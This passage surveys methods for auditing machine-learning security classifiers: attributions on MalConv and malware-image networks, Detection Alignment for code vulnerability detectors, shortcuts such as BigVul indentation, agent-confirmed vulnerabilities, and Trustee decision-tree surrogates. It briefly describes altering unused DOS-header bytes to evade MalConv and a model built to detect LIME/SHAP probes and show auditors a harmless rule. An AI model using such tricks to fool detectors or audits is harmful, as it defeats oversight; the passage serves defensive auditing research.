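MalConv is a convolutional network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes. In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to a version that reads up to one megabyte. They first considered a file full of zeros as the baseline, but MalConv gave it a 20% probability of being malware. They instead used an empty file, which MalConv represents entirely by a padding symbol, because it produced no such response.

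A Windows program starts with a DOS header, a leftover from an older operating system. Further headers contain the information Windows needs to load the program, and the sections that follow hold its code and data. In the malware sample that Demetrio and colleagues present, two of these later headers, the COFF and optional headers, contributed more to the prediction than any other part of the file. The code section also contributed a lot. Some bytes of the DOS header contributed too, although Windows uses only two of its values.

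The DOS header is a clearer sign of a shortcut than the other headers, because the others contain information that human analysts also examine. To test its influence, Demetrio and colleagues altered only unused DOS header bytes in 60 malware files, and MalConv classified 52 of the files as harmless. Changing those bytes can therefore change MalConv's classification, but the test does not show how much MalConv relies on them in ordinary files, because the researchers chose the new values to mislead the network.

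Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, repeated the analysis on 210 malicious and 210 harmless files. They also included BBDNN, a deeper network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes. They squared the attributions and calculated each region's share of the total. The last column here is the remainder:

| Network and files | Code section | Slack bytes | DOS header | Elsewhere |
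|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 53.9% | 25.7% | 4.9% | 15.5% |
| MalConv, malicious | 51.1% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 32.7% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 48.0% | 40.8% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 55.3% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 30.8% |

Slack bytes are unused space that the compiler leaves between sections for alignment. Their large share in harmless files suggests a shortcut that the 2019 analysis did not identify. But all the harmless files came from a Windows 11 system folder, so that share may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its programs.

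The code section's share is also hard to interpret, because a longer section has more bytes that can receive attribution. The 2019 finding about the COFF and optional headers can't be checked against these figures, because both headers fall under "elsewhere". Data appended to the end of a file received no attribution, but 283 of the 420 files were too long for BBDNN to read in full, and 100 were too long for MalConv.

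### Malware drawn as images

Many recent explanations are of networks that classify malware into families from images of the files. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo and colleagues trained six published network designs and averaged the heatmaps for each family. Two of the networks, EfficientNetB0 and DenseNet121, had accuracies of 96.9% and 96.6% on the team's own dataset. For a family named AntiFW, DenseNet121 relied mostly on the top of the image, but EfficientNetB0 appeared to use a different strategy. This difference did not show in their accuracies, as underspecification would predict.

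For the Elkern virus, the heatmap highlighted the header and an area near the end of the file. In that area, the researchers found the strings DVCLAL and PACKAGEINFO, which identify a program written in Delphi. They suggest using these strings as part of a signature for the Elkern family. But the strings come from the development tools, so they could also appear in harmless Delphi programs.

The team also masked the regions that two of the networks had rarely used and trained a vision transformer on the rest. On one public dataset, the transformer's F1 score rose from 0.803 to 0.892. The remaining regions helped to predict the labels, but a region containing a shortcut would also help.

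A second study from the same group, *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), compared HiResCAM and SHAP with maps made by covering parts of the image. For AntiFW, all three highlighted the header. For another family, Lamer, they showed no consistent pattern, although the network classified it reasonably well. After the researchers packed the files, the highlighted area tended to move from the top of the image towards the end, where the packing tool leaves any appended data unchanged.

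de Jonge (2026), in *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, traced the heatmaps back to named file sections. The network had an accuracy of 99.93% on 14 classes, 12 of them malware families. These are the average scores for four sections of Windows files. They are comparable only within a column:

| Section | Contents | Grad-CAM | LIME | SHAP |
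|---|---|---|---|---|
| .rdata | Constants and text | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
| .eh_frame | Data for handling exceptions | 0.685 | 0.357 | 0.389 |
| .data | Initial values of variables | 0.634 | 0.532 | 0.410 |
| .text | Program code | 0.389 | 0.244 | 0.317 |

The .rdata section may score highly because it can contain text specific to a family, such as a ransom note. The compiler generates .eh_frame, however, and that section reveals little about what a program does. De Jonge suggests that the network may have used it to recognise the compiler and so narrow down the possible families. An attacker could remove the section or switch tools.

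Hiding the three highest-scoring sections for each family reduced accuracy to below 50%, so the heatmaps had highlighted regions that affected the network's predictions. But this test did not measure the effect of .eh_frame alone. The harmful code had also been removed from the malware files, so the network could not have learned to recognise it.

*Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?* (Mitu, 2026), another Delft thesis, appears to use the same files. Networks still classified more than 99% of them correctly after Mitu shrank every image to 8 × 8 pixels. A decision tree given only four pixels per file reached 84.5%. In a similar tree with 16 pixels, two of the most influential pixels always came from code sections. Mitu warns that this does not show an understanding of code, because code often occupies the same relative position in a file. A heatmap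 that highlights the right section is therefore not enough to reassure an auditor.

A third thesis, *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026), used ScoreCAM, which weights each feature map by how the class score changes when that map masks the image. For files with a compressed code section, the heatmaps highlighted the code almost as strongly as for ordinary files. Yet when Rietveldt replaced the compressed code with random noise, the F1 score stayed at about 0.999. The network could therefore classify these files without the content of the highlighted section, although it may have tolerated this replacement unusually well because compressed data already looks like noise.

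### Comparing the methods

Warnecke and colleagues compared six methods on detectors for Android malware, malicious PDF files and vulnerable code. They used these criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy measures how quickly the classifier's score falls when the highest-scoring features are removed.
- Sparsity measures how many features have attributions close to zero, since an analyst can examine only a few.
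- Completeness requires a usable explanation for every possible input. (This is not the property of the same name that integrated gradients has.)
- Stability measures how much the top features overlap when the method runs again on the same input.
- Efficiency is the time that one explanation takes.
- Robustness is resistance to deliberate manipulation.

The table gives averages over four detectors. Lower is better for descriptive accuracy, and higher is better for sparsity and stability.

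| Method | Descriptive accuracy | Sparsity | Complete | Stability | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | No | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | No | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | No | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP when the analyst has access to the neural network, and LIME otherwise. The black-box methods worked especially poorly on harmless apps. Removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious, so nearly all the altered copies get the same label, which leaves too little variation to fit the surrogate model. For one Android detector, only 31% of harmless apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious.

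The methods can also contradict each other. For one piece of vulnerable code, the function call wmemset was evidence for the warning according to integrated gradients, but evidence against it according to LIME. Descriptive accuracy can help to choose between them, although a score can also fall because removing features makes the input unlike the training data.

None of the six methods was robust. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP use look unlike real data, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects them. The model then applies a harmless rule to the copies and its real rule to ordinary inputs. This attack matters to an auditor who can only query a vendor's system.

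Despite these weaknesses, the explanations helped Warnecke and colleagues find features in all four detectors that strongly influenced the predictions but had nothing to do with security. The PDF detector, for example, used the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. The explanations also pointed to relevant evidence. For one of the Android malware detectors, integrated gradients and LRP highlighted the same sequence of instructions in every sample of the GoldDream family, which came from the function that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

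### Explanations that do not reflect the model

A convincing heatmap may depend more on the input than on the classifier. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels. Either change should greatly alter the explanations, because the resulting network lacks the rule the original learned.

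Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that produced sharp outlines of objects, gave almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. The result for integrated gradients was less clear because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which can leave the object's outline visible even when the network is random.

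Binder, Weber and colleagues argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that these tests should not be used to rank methods. A meaningless map with enough random variation can score well, while a good explanation may change little when the upper layers are randomized, because the lower layers still determine which signals are strong. A map that fails the test deserves suspicion, but one that passes may still be inaccurate.

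Explanations may not help someone who does not already suspect the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image classifiers that demonstrably relied on an artifact, such as a tag or a blurred background, and then assessed the explanations as if the artifact were unknown. The explanations were ineffective at revealing the artifact, especially when it had no distinct location, as with blur. Some attribution methods also highlighted artifacts that the model did not use.

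However, attribution can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. In the Delft project, early experiments showed that networks concentrated on debugging sections, which real malware often lacks, and the files were stripped of these sections before Rietveldt's main experiments. Lapuschkin and colleagues likewise found the aeroplane padding by grouping heatmaps. But we can't tell from these successes how many other shortcuts attribution missed.

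*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some widely used methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

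An auditor cannot always tell from a feature's attribution whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower a detector's score. For example, two detectors with a single feature t could have the scores f(t) = t and g(t) = 3t − 2t². Both scores are 0 at the baseline t = 0 and 1 at the input t = 1, so any complete attribution method gives t an attribution of 1 in both cases. But the gradients at t = 1 are +1 and −1, so a small increase in t raises the first score and lowers the second.

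The theorems concern what a method can guarantee over a large class of models, so an attribution may still be informative about a particular model. De Jonge's heatmaps, for example, identified important sections much better than random selection. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and testing that directly by running it on suitable inputs.

Even when a classifier is accurate, its explanations still need to be tested for faithfulness. Bhavikatti (2026) compared different ways of turning malware into images in *A Comparative Analysis of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM* and found no direct correlation between a classifier's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations.

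### A procedure for auditors

1. Choose a baseline that the classifier treats as neutral, and record it. For integrated gradients, check that the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores, then try a second reasonable baseline.
2. Apply at least two methods that work differently, such as integrated gradients and LIME. Run any method that uses random sampling several times. If the top features change from run to run, use more samples or discard the result.
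3. Randomise the network's weights and repeat the explanation. If the map barely changes, it may mostly reflect the input.
4. Explain many predictions from every class, including errors, and trace the highlighted parts back to named fields, file sections or lines of code. Report both the total and the average attribution of each part. A section with 100 rows and an average of 0.4 has a total of 40, while one with 5 rows and an average of 0.7 has a total of only 3.5.
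5. Group similar maps as well as averaging them, because an average can hide a shortcut that affects only a few files.
6. Turn each suspicious pattern into a prediction that could prove false. If a network uses .eh_frame to recognise the compiler, then building the same program with a different compiler should change its output, even though the program does the same thing.

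## Comparing a detector's evidence with the vulnerable lines

When Arp and colleagues examined the tokens behind VulDeePecker's predictions, they had to decide for themselves which ones were irrelevant. For many vulnerable functions, however, the patch that fixed the flaw shows which lines caused it. An auditor can measure how much those lines overlap with the lines that influenced the prediction.

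### How a patch marks the faulty lines

BigVul, one of the most widely used datasets of vulnerable code, contains 188,636 C and C++ functions from 348 open-source projects. It draws on changes that fixed publicly reported vulnerabilities, and 10,900 of its functions are labelled as vulnerable.

Under a common rule set out in *LineVD* (2022), a line counts as vulnerable if the fix removed it or if it depends on a line the fix added. The second condition is necessary because many fixes only add a check, so they remove no line that could be marked. The marked lines are usually a small part of the code. *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection* (2025) reports a median of 7% of the lines in BigVul's vulnerable functions.

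### Detection Alignment

Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating line-level localization ability of learning-based code vulnerability detection models*, proposed a measure called Detection Alignment. An attribution method first gives each token a relevance score. The scores are added up within each line and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If r is a line's relevance, and g is 1 for a faulty line and 0 for any other, then

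DA = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

where both sums run over all lines of the function. Here is the calculation for a function with four lines, of which the third is faulty:

| Line | r | g | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The alignment is 0.2 / 2.6, or 0.08. A score of 1 would require full relevance on every faulty line and none anywhere else.

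Pintore and colleagues applied the measure to three transformer-based detectors: CodeBERT and CodeT5, which are language models pretrained on code, and LineVul, which is built on CodeBERT and also points to suspicious lines. They trained each one separately on BigVul, Devign, and PrimeVul, a newer dataset with more accurate labels. All the tests used 18,864 BigVul functions, 1,005 of them labelled vulnerable. They calculated relevance using attention weights from the first and last layers, a version of LRP for transformers, and integrated gradients. The table leaves out LineVul trained on PrimeVul, whose F1 score was below 0.01.

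| Training data | Detector | F1 | DA, first-layer attention | DA, last-layer attention | DA, LRP | DA, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
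| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

CodeT5 and LineVul found nearly all the vulnerable functions in BigVul, but the alignment between their evidence and the vulnerable lines was only about 0.08 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the models based most of their correct warnings on lines without a vulnerability.

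One of their examples is a function that copies a name with strcpy, which keeps writing until the name ends, even if the memory set aside for it is too small. CodeBERT, trained on Devign, correctly flagged the function. But it gave high relevance to five other lines, including a call to memcpy, another copying function. The alignment was 0.3538 / 8.3921, or 0.042. Of the 10,018 vulnerable training samples, 766 contained memcpy and only 36 contained strcpy, so CodeBERT may have learned to treat memcpy itself as a warning sign. Pintore and colleagues do not report how often memcpy occurs in Devign's harmless functions, which one would also need to know to establish that it was a cue.

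### What else could cause a low score

Relevance spread thinly over many lines sharply lowers the alignment score. Suppose a function has 20 lines, and a detector puts full relevance on the one faulty line and 0.2 on each of the others. Its score is 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 0.21, although the faulty line stands out clearly. In a 100-line function with the same pattern, the score would be 0.05. Adding up the tokens' relevance also favours long lines.

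Pintore and colleagues also report no baseline, so it is unclear what score would count as low. If every line has the same relevance, the alignment equals the share of faulty lines, which is 0.07 for the median BigVul function. Relevance drawn at random between 0 and 1 would give about the same alignment. The detectors' scores are therefore close to what an explanation with no information about the fault would give. That fits their conclusion, but an attribution method that fails to reflect the detector would give the same result.

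Missed functions complicate comparisons between detectors. A vulnerable function that the detector fails to flag gets an alignment of zero, so a detector can raise its average alignment by flagging more functions. CodeT5 trained on Devign has the highest alignment by three of the four methods, yet its F1 score of 0.10 is what a program would get by flagging every function in the test set. Misses do not fully explain the tiny alignment scores after training on PrimeVul. CodeT5's F1 score of 0.29 requires a recall of at least 17%, so its average alignment by first-layer attention on the vulnerable functions it did flag was at most about 0.03.

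Some of the marked lines are wrong as well. Developers often fix a vulnerability and tidy up other code in the same change, and BigVul labels every altered function as vulnerable. Risse and colleagues checked 100 functions that BigVul labels vulnerable by hand and found that only 39 were. A perfect detector would not flag the other 61, and each would count as a miss. At that rate, its average alignment could not exceed 0.39. Even in a function with a real flaw, the patched lines may not contain all the evidence. For example, an earlier line that sets a buffer's size may be needed to see that a later line overflows it.

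Finally, each detector read at most 510 tokens of a function, and 426 of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable functions were longer. If a function's faulty lines all come after the cut-off, the detector's alignment on that function is zero regardless of which tokens it relies on.

A better comparison would use only functions that the detector flags, that fit into its input, and whose flaw and faulty lines experts have confirmed. For each function, the auditor would calculate how well the detector's explanation aligns with the faulty lines, then repeat the calculation with the same relevance scores shuffled among the lines. The auditor would also need a detector known to use the faulty line, for example one trained on artificial code in which nothing else separates the classes. If that detector's explanations align far better than the shuffled ones and the audited detector's do not, the low alignment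 is good evidence that the audited detector relies on something else.

### The indentation in BigVul

For LineVul, there is more direct evidence. The researchers behind *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) got an F1 score of 0.27 for LineVul instead of the published 0.91, and went through their preprocessing to find out why. They applied each step to LineVul's original BigVul data, then retrained and tested the model. They did the same with UniXcoder, another pretrained model. These are the F1 scores:

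| Preprocessing | LineVul | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Blank lines removed | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Comments removed | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Spaces at the start and end of lines removed | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Spaces at the start of a line do not affect what a C program does. The researchers changed the training and test data in the same way, so unfamiliar formatting can't explain the drop. Most of LineVul's success on BigVul therefore depended on whitespace. Its accuracy still fell only from 0.95 to 0.94, because most functions in the dataset are harmless.

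A detector that uses indentation would probably spread its relevance over many lines, which would help explain LineVul's low alignment. Trimming the spaces also lowered LineVul's F1 score to 0.40, the same score the plain CodeBERT detector had in Pintore and colleagues' experiment. The two detectors may have processed whitespace differently, but neither study tested this.

The cue a detector relies on depends on the dataset as much as on the detector. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) trained LineVul on SARD, a collection of mostly artificial programs with exactly marked flaws. On this dataset, changing the formatting lowered precision and recall by at most 1%, but changing identifier names lowered precision by more than 67%.

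### UntrustVul

Detection Alignment requires known faulty lines, which a developer who has just received a warning does not have. Tung, Du and colleagues (2025), in *UNTRUSTVUL*, try to judge the highlighted lines without them. Their tool, UntrustVul, considers a line irrelevant if it meets two conditions:

1. The line does not resemble lines that were vulnerable in the past.
2. It does not influence any line that does, either by controlling whether that line runs or by supplying data to it.

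For the first condition, three classifiers vote on each line. Tung and colleagues trained them on about 26,000 vulnerable lines from BigVul, after discarding code changes that seemed unrelated to the reported flaw. This left 2,706 of the 8,736 functions. For the second condition, the tool traces the dependencies between lines.

In their main example, line 7 of a function opens a file without checking whether its name is a link to another file. LineVul flagged the function with almost 100% confidence, but it attributed 27% of the prediction to line 5 and 18% to line 4, which belong to a branch that ends before line 7 runs. Another 19% went to line 8, which only uses the file after line 7 opens it. Line 7 itself received 8%, and line 3, the test that decides whether line 7 runs, received 6%.

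UntrustVul combines these shares into a score by adding up a contribution from each relevant line. A likely vulnerable line contributes its own share. For any other relevant line, UntrustVul adds the line's share to that of the nearest likely vulnerable line, then divides the sum by one plus the number of steps between them. Line 3 is one step from line 7, so the score is (0.06 + 0.08) / 2 + 0.08 = 0.15. A second detector, SVulD, gave 32% to line 7 and 13% to line 3. Its score is (0.13 + 0.32) / 2 + 0.32 = 0.545, so its explanation deserves more trust.

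Tung and colleagues tested the tool on about 115,000 correct warnings from four detectors and four datasets. They counted a warning as untrustworthy if the overlap between the highlighted lines and the vulnerable lines was 0.5 or less. Overlap is the number of lines in both sets divided by the number in either. Between 64% and 93% of the warnings were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The detectors' confidence did not reliably indicate which warnings were untrustworthy, since its correlation with the overlap ranged from −0.19 to 0.11.

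This threshold is strict. If one line is faulty and a detector highlights it along with two others, the overlap is one third, and the warning counts as untrustworthy even though it would lead a developer to the fault. The high share of untrustworthy warnings also inflates UntrustVul's F1 scores, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.94. On BigVul, 81% of LineVul's warnings were untrustworthy, so labeling every warning untrustworthy would give an F1 score of 0.90, higher than UntrustVul's 0.86. UntrustVul's AUC of 0.86 is better evidence that it can distinguish trustworthy from untrustworthy warnings.

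A harmless line that looks like a vulnerable one can also mislead UntrustVul. A detector that flagged every memcpy would often pass its check, because memcpy calls are common among past vulnerabilities.

### Vulnerable functions and their patched versions

Another way to use a patch is to show the detector the function before and after the fix. The two versions usually share their indentation, names and overall structure, so the detector can't use these features to tell the versions apart.

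Ding, Fu and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset partly for this purpose (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024). They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security fix changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability pointed to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. They also removed duplicates, because 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's usual test set were copies of training functions, and they split the data by date. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions, and 5,480 pairs of function versions that share at least 80% of their text.

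StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.3% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. The same model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul, and 18.1% after training on PrimeVul. These are its answers on pairs:

| Answer | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions correct | 35.2% | 2.3% |
| Both flagged | 42.0% | 8.2% |
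| Neither flagged | 20.6% | 88.3% |
| Both wrong | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Guessing at random would put 25% of pairs in each row. The 2.3% is so low mainly because StarCoder2 rarely flagged anything in PrimeVul. It gave the two functions in a pair different answers in only about 20 of the 564 test pairs. It was right for 13 of these and wrong for 7, a split that could easily arise by chance. GPT-4 did no better than random guessing on the pairs, even when asked to reason step by step.

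Newer models have done much better, though unevenly. *TREAT* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 90.8% of PrimeVul pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled both versions vulnerable in 72.4% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-72B labelled both safe in 81.3%. GPT-4.1's result cannot come from cues that the two versions share, but it could come partly from recognising what a typical fix looks like, or from having seen these public fixes during training.

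Researchers still use pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) chose them because a model that reasons about the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. *SBVUL* (2026) took 200 pairs from 104 projects and curated the vulnerable statements instead of relying on the patch alone. It also fetched each function's repository, which provides information that the function does not contain.

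### Evidence outside the function

A detector can highlight the right line and still have no basis for its verdict. Risse and colleagues give the example of a function in the machine learning library TensorFlow that divides by the number of parts it should split data into. If that number is zero, the program crashes. The function does not rule out zero, but the functions that call it might. A detector that flagged every unchecked division would highlight the right line here, but it would raise the same alarm in programs where the number is never zero.

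In the 151 context-dependent functions that Risse and colleagues confirmed, whether the code was vulnerable usually depended on what another function does or the arguments callers pass in, and occasionally on a type declaration, a global setting or the system running the program. Yet in 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed from 2020 to 2024, the detectors' task was to classify single functions. High alignment therefore shows that a detector relied on the vulnerable lines, but not that it could tell a vulnerable program from a safe one.

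Cleaner labels do not solve this problem. PrimeVul favours fixes that change only one function, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that understanding even a one-function fix may require knowledge of the rest of the program. It also finds that giving a model more of the surrounding code does not work well. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), a model instead requests the context it needs. In one example, a function reads a character without checking for the end of the buffer, and whether that is dangerous depends on a type definition and a calling function elsewhere in the code.

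*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) accepts the objection, and its system instead reports the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable. For the TensorFlow function, it might report "if the number of parts can be zero". A developer can then check whether the rest of the program allows that. The paper still uses pairs, on the grounds that a finding that disappears after the fix was probably about the defect. It also reports the average number of findings a developer must examine to confirm one known vulnerability. This number matters because a system that lists every conceivable condition would rarely miss the right one.

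### Findings confirmed by running the code

Current language-model agents can look for the missing context themselves. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes agents searching a whole repository, following data through it, forming a hypothesis, and running code to test it. On CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce real vulnerabilities, the coding agent Claude Code with the model GLM-5.3 succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks.

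An agent's reason for suspecting a function matters less to an auditor if the agent can demonstrate the flaw by running the code. For example, an agent might suspect a function merely because it contains memcpy, then construct an input that makes the program write past the end of a buffer. The flaw is real even though the original reason for suspicion was poor.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) uses a strict check of this kind. An agent submits an input, and a server runs the program on it in a fresh, isolated environment. The program includes sanitizers, which report errors such as reading memory it should not touch. Timeouts and memory leaks do not count. The server identifies each crash by its type and the last three relevant functions called, so inputs that trigger the same fault count only once. A separate program later repeats every run. The researchers also planted dangerous-looking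 code that no input could reach, so an agent could waste time on it but could not get a confirmed finding from it.

A crash may still come from a flaw other than the target. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) used a language model to judge whether each crash matched the target vulnerability. Measured against human-corrected verdicts, the model accepted 451 of 464 successful attempts and wrongly accepted 4 unsuccessful ones. All the errors involved the Linux kernel, where crash reports were less specific than in the two browser engines tested. In one set of runs, a strict automatic rule recognised only 50 of 106 successes.

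An agent's evidence still needs to be compared with the vulnerable lines. *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks* (2026), a study of mobile phone networks, found that a language model without enough information about the protocol focused on irrelevant code and reported flaws that could not occur in practice. The researchers reduced these false alarms by supplying the missing context and having the model write and test attacks.

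According to the survey *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, by November 2026 agents could find and validate vulnerabilities in real software at expert level without human help, even when they used models that anyone can download. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its Claude models in 680 open-source projects, after outside security firms had checked the findings and people had reviewed the reports. It knew of patches for 629. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities now limits progress more than finding them does. The total cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate because it does not show how many candidate findings the reviewers rejected.

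Running code to confirm a finding also works only for flaws that produce a visible failure. A missing permission check may not cause a crash, so the tester needs other proof, such as a user reading a file that should be off limits. Nor can confirmed findings be used to measure what the agent missed. An agent that looks first at functions with suspicious names may never examine a vulnerable function with an ordinary one. An auditor should therefore rerun the inputs behind the confirmed findings and separately measure how many known vulnerabilities the agent finds in code published after its training.

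## Summarising a model as a small decision tree

Attributions explain one prediction at a time, so an auditor who studies a few dozen of them may miss part of a model's overall rule. If a shortcut decides 5% of a detector's predictions, a random sample of 20 explanations has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of missing it. Even a complete list of influential features does not show how the model combines them or which thresholds it uses.

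A surrogate model that copies the classifier on every input, not just near one example, can summarise all the predictions at once. Network researchers often use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a flow's largest packet exceeds 12,000 bytes. An engineer can read each branch, the path from the first question to a verdict, as a rule. Jacobs and colleagues found the Heartbleed timing pattern with their own tree-building tool, Trustee. It only needs to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, so an auditor can use it on a vendor's classifier without access to the classifier's internals.

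### How Trustee builds a tree

Trustee takes a model and a dataset, normally the model's training data. The numbers below are the settings Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with.

1. Run the model on every example and replace the dataset's labels with the model's outputs. The tree will learn to copy the model, including its mistakes.
2. Draw a random sample of 30% of the dataset and divide it into a training part and a test part.
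3. Fit a decision tree to the training part with CART, a standard method that works from the top down and at each point picks the question that best separates the classes.
4. Run the tree on the test part. Wherever it disagrees with the model, add another copy of that example to the dataset, labelled with the model's output. Later samples are then more likely to include the cases that the tree got wrong.
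5. Repeat steps 2–4 fifty times and keep the tree that copies the model best.
6. Prune that tree to the ten branches that handle the most examples.
7. Repeat steps 2–6 ten times. Measure how often each pair of the resulting trees gives the same verdict, and keep the tree that agrees most with the others on average.

Without pruning, the tree for the classifier that detected Heartbleed had 899 nodes, far too many to interpret. Jacobs and colleagues kept its three largest branches, which fit in a small diagram. But pruning removes the rules for rare cases, and these may include a shortcut that affects only a few examples.

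The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped it and ran Trustee 50 times, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of examples. Mohammed and Zhang, who used Trustee on malware classifiers, also retrained the classifier for each run, on samples that overlapped as little as possible. Agreement between trees shows that the result is stable, but all the trees could still be wrong about the model in the same way.

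### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the outputs of the model it copies. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it for a model f and a surrogate T as

fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(T(X), f(X))]

If the loss ℓ is 1 when the outputs of the tree and the model differ and 0 when they match, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. The formula does not use the true labels, so a tree that perfectly copies a useless detector has a fidelity of 1.

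Jacobs and colleagues instead calculate an F1 score, treating the model's outputs as the correct answers. The two measures can differ considerably. Suppose a detector and its tree give these verdicts on 1,000 flows:

| | Tree flags | Tree lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 90 | 10 |
| Detector lets through | 30 | 870 |

The tree and the model agree on 960 flows, or 96%. The tree's precision is 90 / 120 and its recall is 90 / 100, so its F1 score for flagged traffic is only 0.82. For models that output a number instead of a class, Jacobs and colleagues use R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a tree that always predicts the model's average output.

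A single fidelity figure can also hide that the tree copies the detector badly on some group of inputs. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared the fidelity of surrogates across subgroups and found gaps of up to 13.5 percentage points. If an attack makes up 0.5% of flows, a tree can miss it completely and still agree with the detector on the other 99.5%. An auditor should therefore calculate fidelity separately for each kind of attack, and should do so for the pruned tree, since that is the one people read. For the anomaly detector Kitsune, pruning the tree to three branches reduced R² from 0.99 to 0.94.

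### A VPN detector and its three-question tree

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. In 2017, researchers published a convolutional network that distinguished VPN sessions from ordinary ones in the ISCXVPN dataset. Its precision and recall were at least 99.9% for both classes. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the network and measured an average F1 score of 0.955.

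Trustee's tree for this network had only three questions, each about a single byte. It needed no pruning, and it matched the network's classification of every test session, for a fidelity of 1.

To see what the three bytes meant, Jacobs and colleagues looked at the input format. The network read the first 784 bytes of each session's recording file. The first 40 of these were metadata from the recording software, which never crossed the network at all. In ordinary sessions, an Ethernet header followed, with the hardware addresses of the two machines. About 90% of the VPN sessions had no Ethernet header, so the next header, from the Internet Protocol (IP), started 14 bytes earlier. The same byte position therefore held different fields in the two classes:

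| Byte, counting from 0 | Most VPN sessions | Ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Part of the packet's length | Fourth byte of the destination's hardware address |
| 47 | Part of the fragment offset, used to reassemble split packets | Second byte of the sender's hardware address |
| 49 | Protocol number | Fourth byte of the sender's hardware address |

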